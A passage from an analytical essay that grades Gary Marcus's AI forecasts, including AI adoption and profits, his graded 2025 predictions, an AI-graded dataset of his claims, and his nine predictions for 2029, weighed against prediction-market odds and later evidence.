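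Nobody seems to have run that test across the economy for 2024. The closest evidence in the thread is a survey by the consultancy Bain, which found that the average number of AI uses companies had in production, meaning past the trial stage, doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. This counts against Marcus, though the average could still be low if it started low.

#### Did it last?

Habryka thought it would take a year or two to see whether the adoption of 2024 had lasted. Two years on, there is no sign that companies gave up on AI:

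- The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in any business function at 19.8% of firms in early May 2026, and at 37% among those with at least 250 employees.
- TechInformed reported a Census figure of 22% alongside Ramp's data for July 2026. In Ramp's data, 56% of businesses paid for AI. Its customers are keener on technology than most businesses.
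- The share of workers using generative AI every day grew from about 9% in November 2024 to 12% a year later, according to Allen.

Notebookcheck reported that AI use among large firms fell from 13.5% in June 2025 to 12% in August, the first drop since the Census Bureau began asking about it. The drop was brief, and even 12% was well above the earlier trend. In *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024), the Census Bureau had calculated from that trend that the largest firms would need another six years to reach 25%.

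Totals could still rise if many firms gave up on AI, as long as even more new ones replaced them. JPMorganChase's data help test this by distinguishing regular payers from occasional ones. There were about 1.2 regular payers for each occasional one in 2023, when many firms were trying generative AI for the first time. The ratio rose to about 1.4 in 2024 and at least 1.7 in 2025. Among firms that first paid for AI in 2024, median spending also rose slightly over two years, from about $21 to $28 a month.

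Ramp's cancellation rate is less reassuring. If 4% of customers leave each month and none return, about 39% (1 − 0.96¹²) will have left within a year. Some will have switched to another AI company, so fewer than 39% will have given up on AI altogether.

Marcus's prediction holds up poorly if he meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last, because most of it seems to have lasted and much more followed. It holds up better as a claim that adoption in 2024 was modest, since Census Bureau figures show that more than nine in ten firms were not using AI to produce anything. But more than a quarter of workers were using it in their jobs, which is hard to call modest for a technology that had been widely available for less than two years. Habryka's score of 0 seems too low, but the prediction deserves less than half a point.

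### "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways"

According to press reports, OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Anthropic, whose sales were running at around $1 billion a year by December, also spent far more than it earned. By contrast, Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that build AI models, made a net profit of about $73 billion in its financial year to January 2025, more than twice the previous year's.

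The verdict therefore depends on whether Nvidia counts as an AI company. If it does, AI profits were enormous and one company earned most of them, so both halves of the prediction fail. Habryka took this view, arguing that AI companies were making vast profits and that Nvidia alone earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent.

Marcus told Habryka that he was "inventing your own definition" of profits. When Marcus graded himself, about six months before Habryka's critique, he had already left out hardware companies because they profit from chips rather than models. A LessWrong commenter who disputed several of his other points agreed it was pretty clear that he hadn't meant hardware companies. The phrase "split 7-10 ways" also suggests this.

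Habryka also had an argument that doesn't depend on Nvidia. He thought the leading developers looked unprofitable only because they were investing so heavily in their next models. Even if each model earns back more than it cost to train, a company can lose money every year because each new model costs much more than the last. This argument is weaker if moats are weak, which Habryka had mostly accepted. A developer that stops training new models will then soon lose its customers to one that doesn't, so training is closer to a regular cost of staying in business than to an optional investment.

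Habryka added that anyone who had invested based on Marcus's views would have done very badly. Marcus had already admitted being wrong about investors, but a company's valuation depends on the profits people expect it to make, so OpenAI's could rise above $150 billion in a year when it lost billions. Marcus noted that OpenAI did not expect a profit until at least 2029.

Even without Nvidia, "split 7-10 ways" is hard to apply because the developers may have no combined profit to split. If one makes $1 billion and another loses $5 billion, together they have lost $4 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta made large profits in 2024, but mostly from advertising, software and cloud services, and their accounts do not show what they earned from AI models alone. Habryka could name only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that mattered at the model level.

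The prediction is right if it means that model developers would make modest profits at most, but wrong if it means that seven to ten of them would each make some. Marcus seems to have noticed the problem, because he worded his forecast for 2025 more carefully. He wrote that profits from AI models would continue to be "modest or nonexistent", while chipmakers would continue to do well. That version drops the split and specifies which companies count. It would have deserved close to a full point if he had written it in March 2024, but the version he wrote then deserves about half.

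## The nine predictions for 2029 and Marcus's later record

Marcus kept publishing predictions after March 2024. At the end of that year he made 25 for 2025, which he has since graded. In mid-2025 he made nine for 2029, and that December he added a short list for 2026. Nobody can grade the 2029 list yet, but some of its predictions already look much more likely to come true than others.

### The predictions for 2025

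Marcus had high confidence in 17 of the 25 predictions, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two. He was highly confident that companies would endlessly hype AI agents, that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", and that nobody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

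Some time before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that all 25 predictions still seemed on track. In December he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He did not say which one had failed, and he gave no score for the other eight. One of those eight was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. He was apparently still waiting for this in December, since he wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall".

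Several of the 17 predictions were very safe, such as those that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise. But the one about AGI contradicted at least one forecast, Elon Musk's in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

The prediction about agents is harder to grade because it makes an exception for narrow uses. Agents were most useful in programming, and their success there fits the prediction if programming counts as a narrow use.

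The one outside check comes from Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged Marcus correct that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten. Most of the other forecasts for 2025 in Taylor's collection had expected too much of AI, though Taylor cautions that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect impressive AI.

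### Goldblatt's dataset

Dave Goldblatt tried to grade nearly everything Marcus had written on Substack. In March 2026 he published *marcus-claims-dataset* on GitHub, with 2,218 claims from 474 posts going back to May 2022. In his summary, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt found that Marcus was right more often than not when the evidence could be checked, and did best with specific, technical criticisms.

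AI models did the grading, and no person verified their verdicts. Claude scored every claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, using its own judgment. ChatGPT then cross-checked the claims more conservatively, grouping them into 164 themes and relying on AI companies' own documentation.

Goldblatt gave some results by topic in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. He thought the evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and noted that Marcus had made more and more of them even as the evidence against them grew.

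Commenters found two serious problems with the method. First, the dataset does not record why Claude reached a verdict or what sources it relied on. One commenter asked how Claude knew that Tesla's name for its driver-assistance system may cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that there was real evidence for this, but he admitted the dataset did not show it and called the work closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

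The second problem is that many of the supported claims are trivial, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. As in Habryka's total, safe claims count as much as bold ones, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of Marcus's skill as a forecaster.

AI judges also disagree with one another. Lenz, a fact-checking company, asked five leading models to grade about 1,000 claims on a five-step scale from true to false. The grades were not unanimous for 63% of the claims, and for 23% at least two grades were two or more steps apart.

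The dataset is therefore more useful for finding broad patterns than for judging single claims. Its main pattern is that Marcus is better at describing the flaws of AI systems than at predicting a crash. This is a good sign for the 2029 list, because several of its nine predictions are about flaws and none is about a crash.

### The 2029 list

Mowshowitz reviewed the nine predictions soon after Marcus published them and found most of them ambiguous. He also pointed out that forecasting four and a half years ahead is much harder than forecasting nine months ahead.

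The table gives his main objections and the probabilities from a play-money market on Manifold. The market had only seven traders in August 2025 and 16 on 24 March 2026.

| Prediction for 2029 | What Mowshowitz found unclear | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the US basically tied in the LLM race | Which race, and how to decide who won | 17% | 22% |
| "Pure" LLMs still hallucinate | Whether this means at all, or nearly as much as before | 73% | 67% |
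| "Pure" LLMs still make stupid errors | What counts as stupid, and how common the errors must be | 48% | 50% |
| Slim profit margins for LLMs | How slim, and for how many LLMs | 37% | 50% |
| Plenty of jobs in which human experts far outclass AI | Whether physical jobs count | 78% | 76% |
| Some occupations of 2025 no longer exist | Whether this means a decline of 90%, 99% or 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Driverless taxis common, but in under half of cities with 100,000 or more people | Nothing important | 54% | 59% |
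| Domain-specific models still beat general chatbots in many domains | How many domains, and how specific the models | 86% | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over 5 feet tall still demos | What counts as widespread release | 31% | 32% |

The March probabilities add up to 5.33, so the traders expected Marcus to get a little over five of the nine right. That is a rough guide at best, because the person running the market plans to settle each item by "general consensus", so traders have to guess both what will happen and how people will read the wording. The person running the market has promised not to bet because of this settlement method.

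The taxi prediction is the easiest to settle as written, because someone could count the cities. The robot prediction would be easy to settle if "widespread" were given a number. The predictions about hallucinations, stupid errors, vanished occupations and domain-specific models would come true in almost any future if read generously. The jobs prediction would too, unless AI and robots overtake people at nearly everything. The predictions about the US–China race and profit margins could turn out true or false, but a grader would first have to define a tie and a slim margin.

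Two bets with similar dates are not part of this list. In 2022, Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that nobody would build AGI by 2029. His bet with Brundage covers ten tasks and runs only to the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten, but he did not go through them one by one.

### What is a "pure" LLM?

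Marcus limited the predictions about hallucinations and stupid errors to "pure LLMs" and added that alternative architectures might do better. The restriction matters because people increasingly use LLMs inside larger systems, such as agents, which combine an LLM with ordinary software that lets it search the web, run code and test the results.

A success by a system that uses tools or code can't refute a prediction about pure LLMs, as an exchange in the Hacker News thread illustrates. One commenter thought that a system that can't reliably count the letters in a word isn't AI. Another replied that LLMs struggle with this because they receive text in chunks instead of single letters, and that models now write a short program to count them. If the program gives the right answer, a defender of Marcus can still say that the LLM alone would have failed.

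Marcus has long wanted developers to combine neural networks with classical, rule-based programming, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In December 2025, he wrote that it was starting to rise. YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, an admiring profile, reports that in April 2026 he called Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code the biggest advance in AI "since the LLM". His wording suggests that he considers Claude Code more than an LLM.

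One of Marcus's critics on Hacker News agreed that agents are exactly the neurosymbolic systems he has asked for, since the LLM supplies flexible pattern matching and the surrounding code supplies checks, memory and tools. But the critic thought this should improve Marcus's opinion of LLMs, because earlier rule-based systems had never achieved anything comparable without them.

If agents are hybrids, both predictions are nearly certain to come true, but they also matter less, because few people may be using a pure LLM for serious work in 2029. Marcus included the exception from the start, and it fits what he has argued for years, so he can't be accused of inventing it to escape a failure. He is less consistent in using agents as evidence. He counted their unreliability in 2025 as a success for his forecasts about generative AI, so their later achievements should count equally against his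 view of the technology.

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that machines still struggled to "not make stuff up". Mowshowitz accepts that even AGI would probably hallucinate occasionally, but he disagrees with the prediction if it means that the hallucination rate will not fall much. A fair test would ask the best models of 2025 and 2029 the same questions, compare their error rates, and account for how much the errors matter. The critic on Hacker News thinks hallucinations are a minor problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often catch them.

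### The US–China race and profit margins

Marcus had predicted a tie before. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, he wrote in The Spectator that the race for AI supremacy was over, at least for now, and that the US hadn't won it. He also forecast for 2025, with medium confidence, that American and Chinese models would become broadly similar.

Chinese developers had taken only months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Someone interested in long-term advantage might call a lead that short a tie, while someone comparing the best models on a given day might call it an American win. The answer could also depend on the measure. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz criticised a *Wall Street Journal* article on China's progress for treating market share as what mattered most. The traders' 22% suggests that they expect one country, presumably the US, to be clearly ahead in 2029.

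"Slim" profit margins are just as hard to judge, because a company has more than one margin. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion worth of tokens that cost it $4 billion to produce. Its margin on those sales is 60%. If it also spends $8 billion training new models, it loses $2 billion overall, for a margin of −20%. Marcus could be right about the overall margin even though the margin on token sales is far from slim.

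Marcus has mostly focused on overall profits. In December 2025, he wrote that few AI companies other than Nvidia were profitable. In September 2026, he shared a post that called OpenAI structurally unprofitable and put its commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion through 2030. If that figure is right, OpenAI will need enormous revenue to make more than a slim overall profit by 2029.

On 5 November 2026, as share prices fell sharply, Marcus wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the loss at $2.5 trillion. The fall in prices is weak evidence about margins, since a company's share price can fall while its margins are improving.

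### Jobs, occupations and specialised models

Mowshowitz thought the prediction about human experts amounted to saying there would be no singularity, a point at which AI rapidly moves far beyond human abilities. The prediction isn't limited to work on a computer, so plumbers and nurses count. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. If robots stay far from human productivity, physical jobs alone would make the prediction true.

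Digital work would be a much harder test. On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus doubts it, and gave prize-worthy novels as an example of what the best people can still do and AI can't. But few workers write such novels, so the example is weak evidence that there are "plenty" of such jobs. A commenter on Hacker News already considered models better than most developers at understanding a large body of code and answering questions about it. Marcus gave his April 2026 article in Fortune a cautious title, "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

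This is compatible with the prediction that some occupations will no longer exist, because AI could replace people in a few occupations and remain far behind them in many others. At the end of 2024, Marcus thought commercial artists and voice actors had suffered most so far, and he expected few if any radiologists to lose their jobs to AI in 2025. Taken literally, the prediction requires that nobody still makes a living from the occupations in question. Mowshowitz expects it to come true under any reasonable definition, which presumably includes occupations that have shrunk to almost nothing.

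Mowshowitz was even surer about domain-specific models, which Marcus expects to keep their lead in areas such as board games, protein folding and logistics. He argued that even a superintelligence that wanted to win an important chess game would build a better chess program instead of learning to play. The prediction could therefore be true whether general AI is weak or extremely strong. As with "pure" LLMs, it is also unclear which systems belong in the category, since a chatbot that hands a chess position to a chess program could count as either general or domain-specific.

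### Driverless taxis and home robots

The prediction about taxis is that rides will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities with at least 100,000 people. The second part seems very safe, because there are thousands of such cities, and Mowshowitz calculated that the largest half would have about 2.5 billion inhabitants.

Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that only two companies were running a real driverless service in the US at the start of 2026. They were Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, with Waymo well ahead. Brooks did not count Tesla, and General Motors had closed its service, Cruise, in December 2024.

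Waymo's cars also still needed human help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat such a light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that answers were delayed, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

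Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether these services make a profit, which will affect how many cities they reach. The outage also shows that "driverless" needs a definition, although a car that sends a question to a remote worker is still driving itself most of the time. The 59% on Manifold seems low for such a modest claim about cities. Perhaps some traders doubted that rides would be "common", which Marcus didn't define.

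Home robots are the reverse case, where the traders think Marcus is probably wrong but the evidence of 2026 mostly favours him:

- Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* reported that Tesla had not delivered any of its Optimus robots and that none was doing meaningful work in its factories.
- Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, reached a valuation of $39 billion but had not deployed its robots at scale, according to Newcomer.
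- In June 2026, Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) still described a large gap between what robots do in videos and what they can do reliably in the real world.

Brooks is even more pessimistic. He expects robot hands to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical systems.

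But the prediction is about release, and a company can release a robot that isn't very useful. The start-up 1X has offered its humanoid robot Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month, although deliveries were late. In January 2026, Musk promised that Tesla would sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz would bet against Marcus if "widespread release" means that anyone who wants a robot and has the money can get one. By that standard, Marcus could lose even if the robots are bad at housework. He has a much better chance if the phrase means that humanoid robots are common in homes.
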